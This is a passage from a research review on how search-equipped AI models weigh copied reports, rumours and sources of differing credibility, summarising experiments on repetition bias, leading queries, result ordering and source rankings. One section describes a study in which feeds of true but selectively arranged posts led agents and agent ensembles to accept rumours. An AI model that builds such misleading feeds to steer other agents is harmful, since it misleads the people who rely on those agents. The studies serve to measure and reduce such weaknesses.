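None of these percentages measures how many pages share an origin. Visokay and colleagues' count would include a plumber's page about boilers that a model had tidied up, even if the plumber had copied nobody. The study by He and Govindan comes closer because it examines who owns the sites. Among sites with Google advertising accounts, 17.3% of the mostly machine-written ones shared an account with another site, compared with 8.8% of the rest. One account covered 18 sites with over 290,000 posts between them, and each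 site credited all its articles to a single fictitious author. If a search returned three of these sites, they would appear to be three separate publishers despite sharing an account.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated what happens when new pages recombine existing ones. They collected ten pages through Google for each of 1,000 questions. The small model GPT-5 nano then wrote 20 more per question. Each new page blended some of the original ten and used keywords chosen to help it rank. When the new pages made up half of the pool, they took 68% of the top-ten places under a keyword ranker and 76% under a language model ranker. At two thirds of the pool, they took about 80% under either ranker.

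The answers written from these results stayed about as accurate as before, at roughly 70%. Checking accuracy alone would not have revealed that the thirty pages behind each question still came from ten. The simulation resembles a content farm trying to rank high in search results, so ordinary machine-written pages may not crowd out their sources as quickly.

### How ranking and wording gather similar pages

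Copies tend to rank together when a system scores each page separately for relevance. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, describe methods that counter this by lowering a page's score when it resembles pages already picked. This removes obvious duplicates, but similar meaning doesn't reliably show that pages share an origin. Metales and colleagues tried several embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so software can compare their meaning. Typical similarity to the original article was 0.89 to 0.98 for rewrites and 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports of the same event. A filter strict enough to remove the rewrites would also remove many of the independent reports that corroborate the original.

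The origin may be missing from the results. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research which found that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. An assistant may therefore be able to read a blog's version of a story but not the original newspaper report and any caveats it included.

The wording of the question matters as well. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked people for their views on subjects such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and then for the search terms they would use. The terms tended to reflect what people already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). In a related study about food and drink, only 8% said they had chosen their terms to confirm a belief.

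Even so, a slanted search can have a large effect. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and participants' opinions afterwards differed in the direction of their search. In a check using searches about caffeine, the difference disappeared when everyone saw the same results under different search terms. The wording had changed people's opinions by determining which pages they saw. Similarly, "Is the phone launching in March?" is likely to bring up more pages that mention March than "When is the phone launching?"

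An assistant writes its own queries, so it could correct for a leading question. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether models do this, using made-up documents about invented people and events. In some trials, the user's question included a wrong guess and a request to check it. The guess reduced how often searches returned any document with the correct answer, by 55.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 41 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models' accuracy fell by more than 40 points.

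The guess hardly changed what four Claude models found, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 5, although Haiku still gave more wrong answers. The test probably exaggerates the effect on retrieval because its search tool matched keywords, so a query that included the guessed name favoured pages with that name. Commercial engines also match by meaning, but an invented label such as "September 2025 Perspectives update" is a distinctive search term that few pages would contain except those that repeat the story.

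The order of the results can also affect what a model reads. Xiao and Yu showed models a page of three results, one supporting a wrong answer, one supporting the right answer and one neutral, and allowed them three searches or document openings in total. Putting the wrong document first clearly raised the share of wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full, order made almost no difference to nine of them. With the wrong document listed first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right document in 58 trials and never gave the wrong answer in them. In the 142 trials where it didn't open the right document, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the right document but still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those trials.

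## Whether models count copies as confirmation

Copies of a claim mislead an assistant only if it counts them as separate confirmation. Researchers test for this by keeping the evidence the same, changing how many times it appears, and checking whether the answer changes. A second copy should hardly change the answer of a model that weighs evidence correctly.

### Repeated text and second sources

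In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) ran such a test on 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models date from 2024 and 2025, come from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and have between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The researchers built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities. The two tables in a pair disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters, and both versions were equally plausible. Because the entities were invented, the models couldn't choose between the versions from memory.

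Each model had to answer a question about the disputed detail with A or B. Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability it gave to each letter, first with no sources named and then with a source for each table. The change in probability measures the model's preference for one source over the other. For example, if a model gives A a probability of 50% with no sources named, and 40% once table A comes from a social media user and table B from a government agency, it prefers the agency by 10 points. If A then rises to 70% when table A appears twice, repetition has shifted the preference by 30 points and reversed it. The researchers ran every pair in both orders because a model's answer can depend on which table comes first.

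With one table on each side, most of the models leaned towards the agency. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways:

| What the model saw for the social media version | Users behind it | Times the table appeared | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| Two users named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |

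A second user could corroborate a detail by finding it out independently. But naming a second user above the same table made little difference, and the models still favoured the agency. Showing one user's table twice adds no evidence, yet it shifted the models almost five times as far, and all 13 then favoured the repeated version. Most of the shift in the top row therefore seems to come from the repeated text rather than the larger number of sources.

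Repetition also made the models more likely to choose a claim with no source. They preferred the version with a named source when each version appeared once, but mostly switched to the unsourced version when it appeared twice. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither version had a source.

### From one report to ten

An assistant that searches for a rumour may find only pages that agree. Metales and colleagues tested this simpler case with 80 false claims about invented people, in the style of "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". Four models from 2024 and 2025 acted as judges. Each read a claim along with some reports of it, credited to invented outlets, and answered True or False. Without any report, the judges accepted at most 1% of the claims. With reports, they accepted these shares:

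| Judge | 1 report | 3 identical copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 3 reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% | 100% |

Showing three copies of a report instead of one changed phi4's answer from False to True on 55 claims and Llama's on 52. Neither model changed any answer from True to False. Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so extra copies could change little. Pro accepted 64% of claims after one report and 76% after three copies, but the rise wasn't statistically significant because 22 claims switched to True and 12 to False.

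Pro accepted all 80 lies when the three reports used different words, though it had seemed fairly resistant to identical copies. It may have been discounting identical text, which would protect it from reprints but not from rewritten versions. Llama did the opposite, accepting far fewer claims when the wording varied.

Metales and colleagues then allowed a third answer, "Unsure". Given one report, phi4 answered True to 33% of the lies and Unsure to the rest. Given three copies, it answered True to 96%. Pro answered True to 11% with one report, 59% with three copies, and 100% with three versions worded differently. The True-or-False test had hidden most of the effect of copies on Pro. In that test, Pro often answered True after one report when it would have answered Unsure if allowed, so copies had less room to raise the figure.

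The number of outlets mattered as well as the number of copies. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 3B accepted none of the claims, phi4 accepted 62% and Pro 61%. Schuster and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, as one of 13 models, and found that one user's repeated table was enough to sway it. Their task asked the model to choose between two contradictory tables, while this one asked it to judge a single claim. A model's repetition bias on one task is evidently a poor predictor of its bias on another.

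Llama and phi4 both accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, while the Gemini models did not. The longer prompt doesn't explain phi4's drop, because phi4 still accepted 93% of the lies when the three copies were mixed with seven unrelated reports. Some of its answers ran past the length limit before reaching a verdict and were counted as rejections, but excluding them only raises its acceptance rate with ten copies from 50% to 61%. Ten identical reports may look suspicious. That would also fit the results when the three identical copies were attributed to Reuters, AP and BBC News, since rival news organisations don't normally publish the same text under their own names. Acceptance fell from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Pro.

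### How much the artificial tests exaggerate

One objection is that forcing models to answer and asking them about invented people make them look worse than they are. The "Unsure" results mostly resolve the concern about forced answers, at least for phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The objection is stronger for the test with the tables. In a separate run with one table on each side and no sources, Schuster and colleagues offered the option "Can't be answered". Nine of the 13 models gave it a probability of 20% or less, but the three larger Qwen models and the largest Llama gave it 30% to 59%. Those four might have declined to choose in the repetition test too, if that option had been available.

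The invented people are a bigger problem. A model that knows nothing about Ta Tasken has only the reports to go on, and it isn't foolish to accept them, because newspapers usually get birthplaces right. Flash's 93% acceptance rate on a single report may even be more sensible than Llama's 6%. The acceptance rates by themselves therefore show little about double counting, and the evidence for it is how they change when identical copies are added.

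Models are less likely to accept a false claim when they can already answer the question correctly. Metales and colleagues also tested false claims about questions the models could answer. With no supporting report, phi4, Flash and Pro accepted 6% or 7% of these claims. With three copies of a report, phi4 accepted 24%, Flash 31% and Pro 16%. With three differently worded versions, the figures were 25%, 51% and 31%. These results compare three reports with none, so some of the rise may come from the first report alone. They suggest that the rates for invented people would greatly overestimate how often models accept a false answer to a question such as where Napoleon was born.

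Speculation is more like the invented people. Nothing in a model's training could contain the launch date of a phone whose maker hasn't chosen one. But the model may still have an expectation, based on past launches, and Kawada and Kellis studied how such expectations combine with outside evidence. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve models, mostly on reasoning problems in which a tool, document or user proposed an answer. In their account, the model's final log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) for the proposed answer over an alternative are

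*w* × (log-odds before the evidence) + (push from the evidence)

Bayes' rule requires *w* to be 1, so that the earlier opinion counts in full. Kawada and Kellis measured values between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems. Suppose a model starts at 9 to 1 against an answer and *w* is 0.4. The odds against the answer fall to 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1, before the evidence is counted. This could help explain why a single report is enough for some models.

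Kawada and Kellis also found that models adopt outside errors more readily when those errors match ones the models were already likely to make. A model may lean towards the obvious guess, March, before it searches because it knows the same past launches as the bloggers it finds. Their agreement with it then looks like confirmation.

In these trials, each new piece of evidence had less effect than the one before it. The later pieces should have had more effect than they did if they were independent, and less if they were copies.

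### Telling a model that reports share a source

Some models discount copies when the prompt identifies them as copies. In another version of their test, Metales and colleagues added a note to the prompt that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the lies, with either three or ten copies. Flash's acceptance fell to 79% with three copies and 20% with ten. The note made no significant difference to phi4 (82%) or Llama (74%).

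A table listing each outlet and its original source, with no instructions for using it, worked about as well on Pro (1%) and better on Flash (49%) and Llama (42%). It had no effect on phi4. A false note that the copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance for any of the four models.

Pro overreacted to the note, though. It accepted 64% of the lies on one unlabelled report, and reprinting doesn't weaken a report, so its acceptance shouldn't have fallen below that. With the note, Pro also rejected true claims about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning rather than counting sources. Pro did better when it was allowed to answer "Unsure", and it then gave that answer for every claim. When the note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%, so a note can alert Pro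 to copies it would otherwise miss. Flash and phi4 ignored the same note.

Shao and colleagues tested more recent models in October 2026, on problems with an exact correct answer. Each problem had two sources with three reports each, generated by the model of shared sources described earlier. The prompt gave the starting probability, the reliability of a report, the degree of dependence and the source behind each report, so the model being tested only had to work out how probable the claim was.

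Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the correct probability in 2,974 of 2,976 problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 2,975. In a side experiment, the researchers replaced one report with a fresh report from the same source, an exact copy or a paraphrase. Opus and Sol adjusted their probabilities by exactly the right amount for a fresh report, and treated copies and paraphrases almost identically. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to rewording very differently, but in this experiment the prompt identified where each report came from.

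Among the smaller models, some double counted evidence and one mostly ignored it. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement at every level of dependence. When the three reports were pure copies, and so worth one report, it counted them as 2.9. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, counted them as 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna hardly responded to the reports at all. Its most common answer was the starting probability, and at the middle levels of dependence it counted three agreeing reports as less than one.

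These models differ in setup as well as size. Opus and Sol reasoned before they answered, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off but could write some working before the answer. When Shao and colleagues later told Haiku to give only its answer, it solved 75 of the 998 problems, down from 375. Schuster and colleagues also allowed no working, which is a reason to expect less repetition bias from a model that has time to reason.

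The strong results also depended on exact information. In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues withheld most of the numbers and described the dependence in words, using four levels. Opus then matched the full-information answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 in the original test. The lower scores aren't really a failure, since no reader could have calculated the exact answer from words alone. Both models still gave agreeing reports less weight when the dependence was higher. At the lower of the two middle levels, Opus counted three agreeing reports as 1.86 when the right figure was 1.70, a small error compared with Haiku's.

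Information about sources can also make a model too cautious. According to Shao and colleagues, *Copies or Sources?* (Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that statements about sources reduced the effect of documents that weren't copies. The reduction was 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, which lowers the odds by about 4% to 11%. This is much smaller than the note's effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Noticing a shared source and acting on it

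Outside these experiments, models aren't told how much their sources depend on one another. At best, the text mentions who got the story from whom. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested whether 13 models notice such details and whether they use them. In its fictional scenarios, observers disagree about something, such as where an item is or what a schedule says, and messengers pass on the observers' records. One set of questions asked which record a message came from. In separate requests, the model had to choose which version to support.

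By changing one feature at a time, Zhang and colleagues could separate three things that a simple count of reports mixes together. The figures are changes in how often a model chose the version that the reports supported, in percentage points:

| Model | Same report repeated | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |
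| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +5.7 | +58.7 |

Each column measures the change from the one before it. A model that only counted reports would show large numbers in the first two columns and nothing in the last. GPT-5.4 comes close to the correct pattern, since it barely responded to repetition but responded very strongly to a separate record. GPT-6 Sol moved away from a version when the report supporting it was repeated. Claude Opus 4.7 is the exception in this group, because repetition and a second messenger together moved it by 27 points, as much as a separate record did.

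This is the best evidence against the premise that models count copies, at least when the text states who passed on what. But the result doesn't hold in every situation, even for the same model. In another part of the test, where the observers also differed in how often they had been right before, separate records moved GPT-5.4 by 70 points and Claude Opus 4.7 by 55, but GPT-6 Sol by only 0.7. Sol had correctly answered every question about where the messages came from, but it followed the observers' past accuracy almost completely, so other information could have little effect.

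The same gap between noticing and using appears with real medical research. A clinical trial often produces several papers about the same patients, so a second paper isn't necessarily a second trial. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) took the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines and gave models the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The study also used two later papers, a new analysis of STRIVE and a report of a separate trial, ARISE.

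When asked which later paper was independent, GPT-5.5 chose ARISE in all ten attempts. In separate requests, the researchers added the later STRIVE paper to the evidence and asked the model to judge the claim. GPT-5.5 wrongly marked that paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts. It made the same mistake with an asthma drug and a kidney drug, for a total of 15 out of 15 attempts. But it always treated exact repeats as adding nothing. The small open model Qwen3-4B showed the same contrast on the two drugs for which it gave usable answers.

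Three drugs are a small sample, and running the same request five times doesn't make it larger. A new analysis can add something useful, so the model would have been right to give the later STRIVE paper some credit, but it was wrong to call the paper independent. GPT-5.5 evidently had the information it needed. In the kidney example, it stopped making the mistake in all five attempts once the prompt stated either how the papers were related or a general rule about papers from the same study.

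Kawada and Kellis found an even starker version of this gap on logic problems with fixed constraints. Models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it then adopted that answer in 93% to 100% of cases when it was presented as outside evidence. A model's ability to spot a problem when asked about it is therefore weak evidence that it will account for the problem when writing an answer.

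Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol can discount dependent reports almost perfectly when the prompt describes how the reports depend on one another, but web pages rarely include this information. A blog may credit the forum post it took a rumour from, link to another blog that does, or credit nobody. Even when a page gives credit, the assistant may not see it if the search system passes on only the paragraph that best matches the query.

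When copies carry no credit, the model has to compare the pages themselves, and word-for-word copies are easier to recognise than rewrites. GPT-5.5 handled exact repeats well, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer lies in identical reports than in reworded ones. Krishna and colleagues cite a test called GroupQA (Naphade, 2026) in which paraphrased repetition could persuade models more than distinct supporting documents did. This weakness matters more for rumours, which are easy to reword, than for agency stories that newspapers reprint in full.

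None of these experiments gave Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol a set of ordinary web pages and left the model to work out which ones were copies. Both might do better than the older models. They have shown that they can do the arithmetic once the copies are identified.

In the phone example, a strong assistant that saw "according to a forum post" on all nine pages could reasonably treat them as one report. If only two of the nine credited the post, the assistant would have to guess that the other seven got the March date from the same place. Without that guess, it would count up to eight separate reports instead of one.

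### Several agents reading one feed

Double counting can also happen after a system reads the pages. Some systems send out several agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), then combine their reports. If the agents read the same pages, their agreement comes from shared sources, even if none of those pages was copied from another.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system with 1,090 rumours from six news events. For each rumour, GPT-4.1 mini arranged true fragments into a feed of social media posts that hinted at the rumour without stating it as fact. In one feed about the 2014 hostage-taking in a Sydney café, some posts described hostages at the windows and others gave a count of 13 people. An agent concluded that there were 13 hostages, although no post had established who was included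 in the count.

Hu and colleagues tested 14 models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families. On average, the proprietary models accepted 74.4% of the rumours and the open-weight models 70.3%. They then combined the verdicts of five agents that had each read the same feed separately. With a majority vote, the system still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. When a further model reviewed the feed and the five agents' reports, which included their reasoning and stated confidence, it accepted 57.7% to 69.5%.

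These feeds were built to mislead, so the rates are a poor guide to how often agents accept rumours in ordinary use. The reviewing model also read the feed, so we can't tell from its verdicts how much the agents' agreement swayed it. The majority vote is easier to interpret because it depends only on agreement. All five agents had read the same misleading posts, so adding more agents would do little to correct the error.

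## Whether models give better sources more weight

Copies of a rumour would do less harm if models knew which pages to believe. The argument assumes that they don't correct enough for how well informed their sources are, but a "good source" can mean at least four things:

- *Reputation* is how highly people think of the source in general.
- *Past accuracy* is how often its earlier claims proved true.
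- *Access* is whether it was placed to know this particular fact.
- *Checking* is whether it tried to confirm the claim before publishing.

A good reputation, a record of being right, access to people who know, and confirmation of the claim tend to go together. Newspapers often earn a good name by being right, and they are right more often when their reporters talk to people who know and then confirm what they hear. But a respected newspaper can have the first two without the others when it passes on a rumour. Suppose its technology page reports a March launch based on a forum post. The paper's reputation and record are as good as ever, but nobody there knows the date or has confirmed it, so on this question the paper is hardly a better source than the forum.

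By contrast, an engineer at the phone's maker who posts the date under a made-up name may have perfect access but no reputation. Readers can't tell that engineer from someone who only pretends to work there, so they can't give the access its full weight. If a newspaper quotes the engineer anonymously, its reputation gives readers some reason to believe that the paper confirmed where the engineer works.

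A prize-winning chemist who predicts inflation earned their reputation and track record in chemistry. Some of that record may carry over if it reflects careful habits, but the chemist has no better information about next year's prices than anyone else who follows the news.

Official bodies can have an interest in the answer. The phone's maker knows its launch date better than anyone, but it may want people to keep buying the current model. That is a doubt about honesty, which none of the four covers. How much to doubt the maker also depends on what it says. A company that admits a delay is easy to believe, because the admission costs it money. People seem to allow for such interests. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific findings less credible once they learned that the funding was private.

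### Official and popular sources

Most experiments on models test reputation. In their test with contradictory tables, Schuster and colleagues compared four types of invented source: government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals. The overall ranking put government first and newspapers second, with individuals and social media users behind. Of the 13 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, 11 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a version with a source of any type to one with none. (Repetition could reverse these preferences, as the previous section described.)

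This ranking may reflect more than deference to officials. The researchers matched the agencies to the subject, so a town's "Civil Registry" might vouch for a person's details, and a registry is well placed to know when someone was born. The test can't show whether the models were responding to an agency's access to the facts, its official status or both.

When Schuster and colleagues gave the newspapers circulation figures and the social media accounts follower counts, all the models tended to favour the more popular source. But a large circulation is no sign that a newspaper is right about where a particular company has its headquarters. Most models also slightly favoured newspapers from the same place as the subject, people with academic titles, women and older people. Of these traits, being local is the best reason to give a source more weight, since a local newspaper probably has better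 information about a local building, but its effect was weak.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. They made 15 such comparisons with each of the 13 models, 195 in all. In 139, the model's stated preference matched its choices between tables and was significantly stronger. In 38, the model significantly preferred one source when choosing between tables and the other when asked. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, favoured younger people in their choices but older people when asked.

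*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found similar mismatches between stated preferences and actual choices in 12 models, most of them small. GPT-4.1 Mini favoured news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but sources with more followers when choosing between stories. A model's stated preferences are therefore a poor substitute for observing its choices.

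Most of these models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when the tables had no sources, even though it was the only justified reply. Naming a source for each table changed little. Seven of the 13 models still gave that option a probability below 4%, and the four most cautious gave it 40% to 56%. Choosing an answer is more defensible when the sources are named, because a registry and an anonymous account aren't equally likely to be right. But the changes followed no clear pattern. When sources were added, the probability of "Can't be answered" rose from 46% to 56% for Qwen2.5 14B and fell from 59% to 46% for Qwen2.5 32B.

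Real outlets made much less difference. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models, the newest of them GPT-5, with 132 news outlets. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. Then they told it that a certain outlet had given a figure, which was usually wrong, and asked again. A model that weighs sources well should shift its answer further toward the figure when the outlet is more reliable.

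The models gave more reliable outlets barely any more weight. The correlation between how far a model's answer moved and the outlet's reliability, taken from a composite of several expert ratings, was 0.03. The correlation with the outlet's popularity was 0.07, also close to zero. When two outlets were compared on the same question, the more reliable one moved the model further only 51% or 52% of the time. Larger and newer models were better at resisting wrong figures but no better at telling outlets apart. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers, the highest share of any model, but its correlation with reliability was still 0.03.

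The problem was partly that the models didn't use the information they had about outlets' reliability. In another version, they had to rate the outlet's reliability before revising their answer. These ratings agreed moderately with the experts' scores (0.41). The revisions then followed the models' own ratings to a fair degree (0.46), but still followed the experts' scores only weakly (0.09).

These weak effects seem at odds with the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. One likely reason for the difference is that a registry and a social media user differ far more than two news outlets do. Another is that the test with tables offered two equally plausible answers that differed only in their source, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues gave the model one figure to compare with its own.

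### The case against ranking by institution

It isn't obvious that models should follow such rankings more closely. Schuster and colleagues, who think trust in institutions is generally good, argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. Industries can lobby and capture the bodies that regulate them. Institutions also tend to reproduce inequalities in the wider society, so people on the margins can be more credible than the official view and still go unheard. If tenants say their building has had no heating for a week and the housing authority says the boiler works, any general ranking would put the authority first, even though the tenants live in the building.

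Individuals can also know more. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

Institutions still matter. If a model has only a registry's date of birth and a stranger's conflicting one, it should use the registry's, because institutions keep records and have reputations to protect. But it shouldn't rank sources the same way for every question.

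Speculation is another reason to avoid a fixed ranking of sources. When a respected newspaper repeats a rumour without new evidence, a model that ranks sources by institution still gives the rumour the newspaper's full weight. An assistant limited to a curated set of respected outlets could make the same mistake.

### Giving models background on the outlets

Fact-checking offers a more practical test, because someone has already established the answer. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, built the CONFACT dataset from 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, searched Google for it in September 2024 and saved the top ten pages. They kept the 611 claims for which GPT-4 found pages supporting each answer. One of these claims was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit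 the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. Its search results included conflicting pages from the BBC and from Mehr News Agency, which the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates as untrustworthy.

Three small open models then answered each question from the five most relevant paragraphs. The researchers tried several ways of using the outlet ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. These are the percentages of correct answers:

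| Use of the outlet ratings | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Remove pages from outlets with low credibility | 71.5 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| Move paragraphs from credible outlets up the ranking | 67.8 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Show a description of the outlet with each paragraph | 73.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

Showing the description raised all three models' scores, by 0.8 to 2.3 points. Removing pages made almost no difference, and changing the ranking lowered them. Ge and colleagues suggest that credible outlets don't always have the paragraph that best answers the question, and that a model may need to see a misleading page to recognise what is wrong with it.

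The scores look less impressive given that 486 of the 611 claims were false, so a program that always answered "No" would be right 79.5% of the time. A majority vote across the paragraphs scored almost the same, 79.5% to 79.9%. It did badly on the true claims, for which, according to Ge and colleagues, most of the retrieved evidence was misleading.

For that reason they also report macro-F1, a measure that gives the true and the false claims equal weight. Majority voting scored about 46 out of 100 on it, against 70.8 for Mistral answering directly and 73.1 for Mistral with the descriptions. Llama's score rose from 66.1 to 68.0 with the descriptions. The study's text mentions a 10-point gain for Llama, but its results show a gain of at most 3.2 points on these claims when the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

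Background on outlets helped a little, at least with small models from 2023 and 2024. In a side test, four researchers judged 20 of the claims and did about as well with the ratings (50%) as without them (49%). That sample is tiny, but there is a good reason not to expect ratings to help much. A rating sums up an outlet's reputation and past accuracy, so it can't show whether the outlet had asked Pogba, who was best placed to know.

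### Following a record of accuracy

Some models make very good use of past accuracy when the prompt spells it out. In one part of their test, Zhang and colleagues had two observers disagree. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight, which is no better than tossing a coin between two answers. The researchers then swapped the two records and kept everything else the same. In separate requests, they asked which observer had the better record. The table gives results for six of the 13 models:

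| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Change in choices when the records were swapped (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |

Zhang and colleagues don't treat either choice as correct, but when two observers differ only in their records, there is no reason to follow the one with the worse record. By that standard, the ideal change is 100 points, which GPT-6 Sol achieved. Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the better record but didn't use it. As with copied reports, a model can notice relevant information without using it.

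Models can also rely too much on a source's track record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), two people in an invented village forecast the river's level for twenty weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rated claims from 0 to 100. They rated new river forecasts 15.5 to 41.1 points higher when the better forecaster backed them than when the other did.

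Five of the six models also trusted the better forecaster more about the natural causes of other events, such as whether goat pens had caused a summer fever, by 18.2 to 30.3 points. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the advantage was about as large as it had been for the river. A good record with rivers may be a sign of general care, but it seems unlikely to justify that much extra trust about the causes of a fever. The models gave the forecaster almost no extra credit for explanations that involved spirits, so they limited their extra trust mostly to natural causes rather than to rivers.

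Models weigh sources better when they know them. Khan and colleagues had models recommend papers for a seminar while changing the journal or conference each paper was labelled with. The models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, and 19% when it was computer vision. This shows that they consider a journal's field when recommending papers, but not that they would doubt a claim about computer vision because it came from a medical journal.

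### Checked, or only presented that way

Readers can rarely watch a source check a claim, so they have to judge by signs of checking, such as a described method or precise figures. In 2024, Wan and colleagues studied which evidence sways language models. Schuster and colleagues point out that this study examined the evidence's relevance and style but not its source. Later experiments have tested the effect of the source, and one also tested whether the right style can hide an impossible claim.

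In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), six models read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure, such as how many customers a company keeps, and one disagreed with the rest. In some versions, that source described a sensible method and gave valid statistics. In others, its statistics were impossible, such as a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400, where about 2 points would be normal.

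The valid statistics moved the models' estimates further towards that source, and the impossible ones produced about 74% of that extra shift. Yet all six models spotted the flaw at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the customer claim by itself. In the chat, Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the figure in only 15% of its reasoning traces, and in 65% of those traces it endorsed the source anyway.

A method full of irrelevant jargon had little effect, so the models weren't swayed by just any technical language. Telling GPT-5.4 exactly which statistics to check lowered its reliance on the impossible figures by 0.22 and on the valid ones by only 0.04, on a scale where 1 means following the source completely. The habit was therefore not quite as fixed as Pradhan and Goley conclude, since they say this instruction produced only general suspicion.

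A claim's format might also make it look verified to the model. Search results usually arrive as *tool results*, messages marked as the output of a program that the model called. If models trusted that format regardless of its content, a guess would gain weight just by appearing in search results. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5 in August 2026. The model had to give the colour code for an item or abstain, and the only code it saw for that item was usually wrong.

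The model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when the code was in a tool result, and in none of 22 when it was in one of the assistant's own earlier remarks. In a repeat four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 and none of 24. A retrieved record and an unsupported remark differ in more than format, so these results don't by themselves show that the model gives tool results more authority. In a third experiment, Bronder therefore announced two records in advance, one a tool result and one in plain text, and varied which of them contained the wrong code. The model gave that code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the plain text.

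Plain text was therefore enough once the prompt introduced it as a record. Because plain text already had the maximum measurable effect, the experiment couldn't show whether the two formats carry equal weight. It also used only one model and one artificial task, in which it was reasonable to give the only available code.

In the first experiment, some tool results had extra fields that marked the record as "unchecked" and warned that retrieval is not verification. When the code in the record was wrong, the model gave it in 15 of 24 trials with the warning and 14 of 24 without. When the code was right, the model gave it in 3 of 12 trials with the warning and 11 of 12 without. The model had no way to tell right codes from wrong ones, so the two sets can be combined. In total, it used the record in 18 of 36 trials with the warning and 25 of 36 without. The warning may have made the model somewhat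 more careful, but with so few trials the difference could be chance.

When Bronder gave the model a reliable tool for checking the code, the model used it in all 144 conversations and never gave a wrong answer, but no tool can reliably check a launch date that the maker hasn't announced.

### Being placed to know

Access is what speculators lack, and it is also what researchers have tested least, although a few experiments come close.

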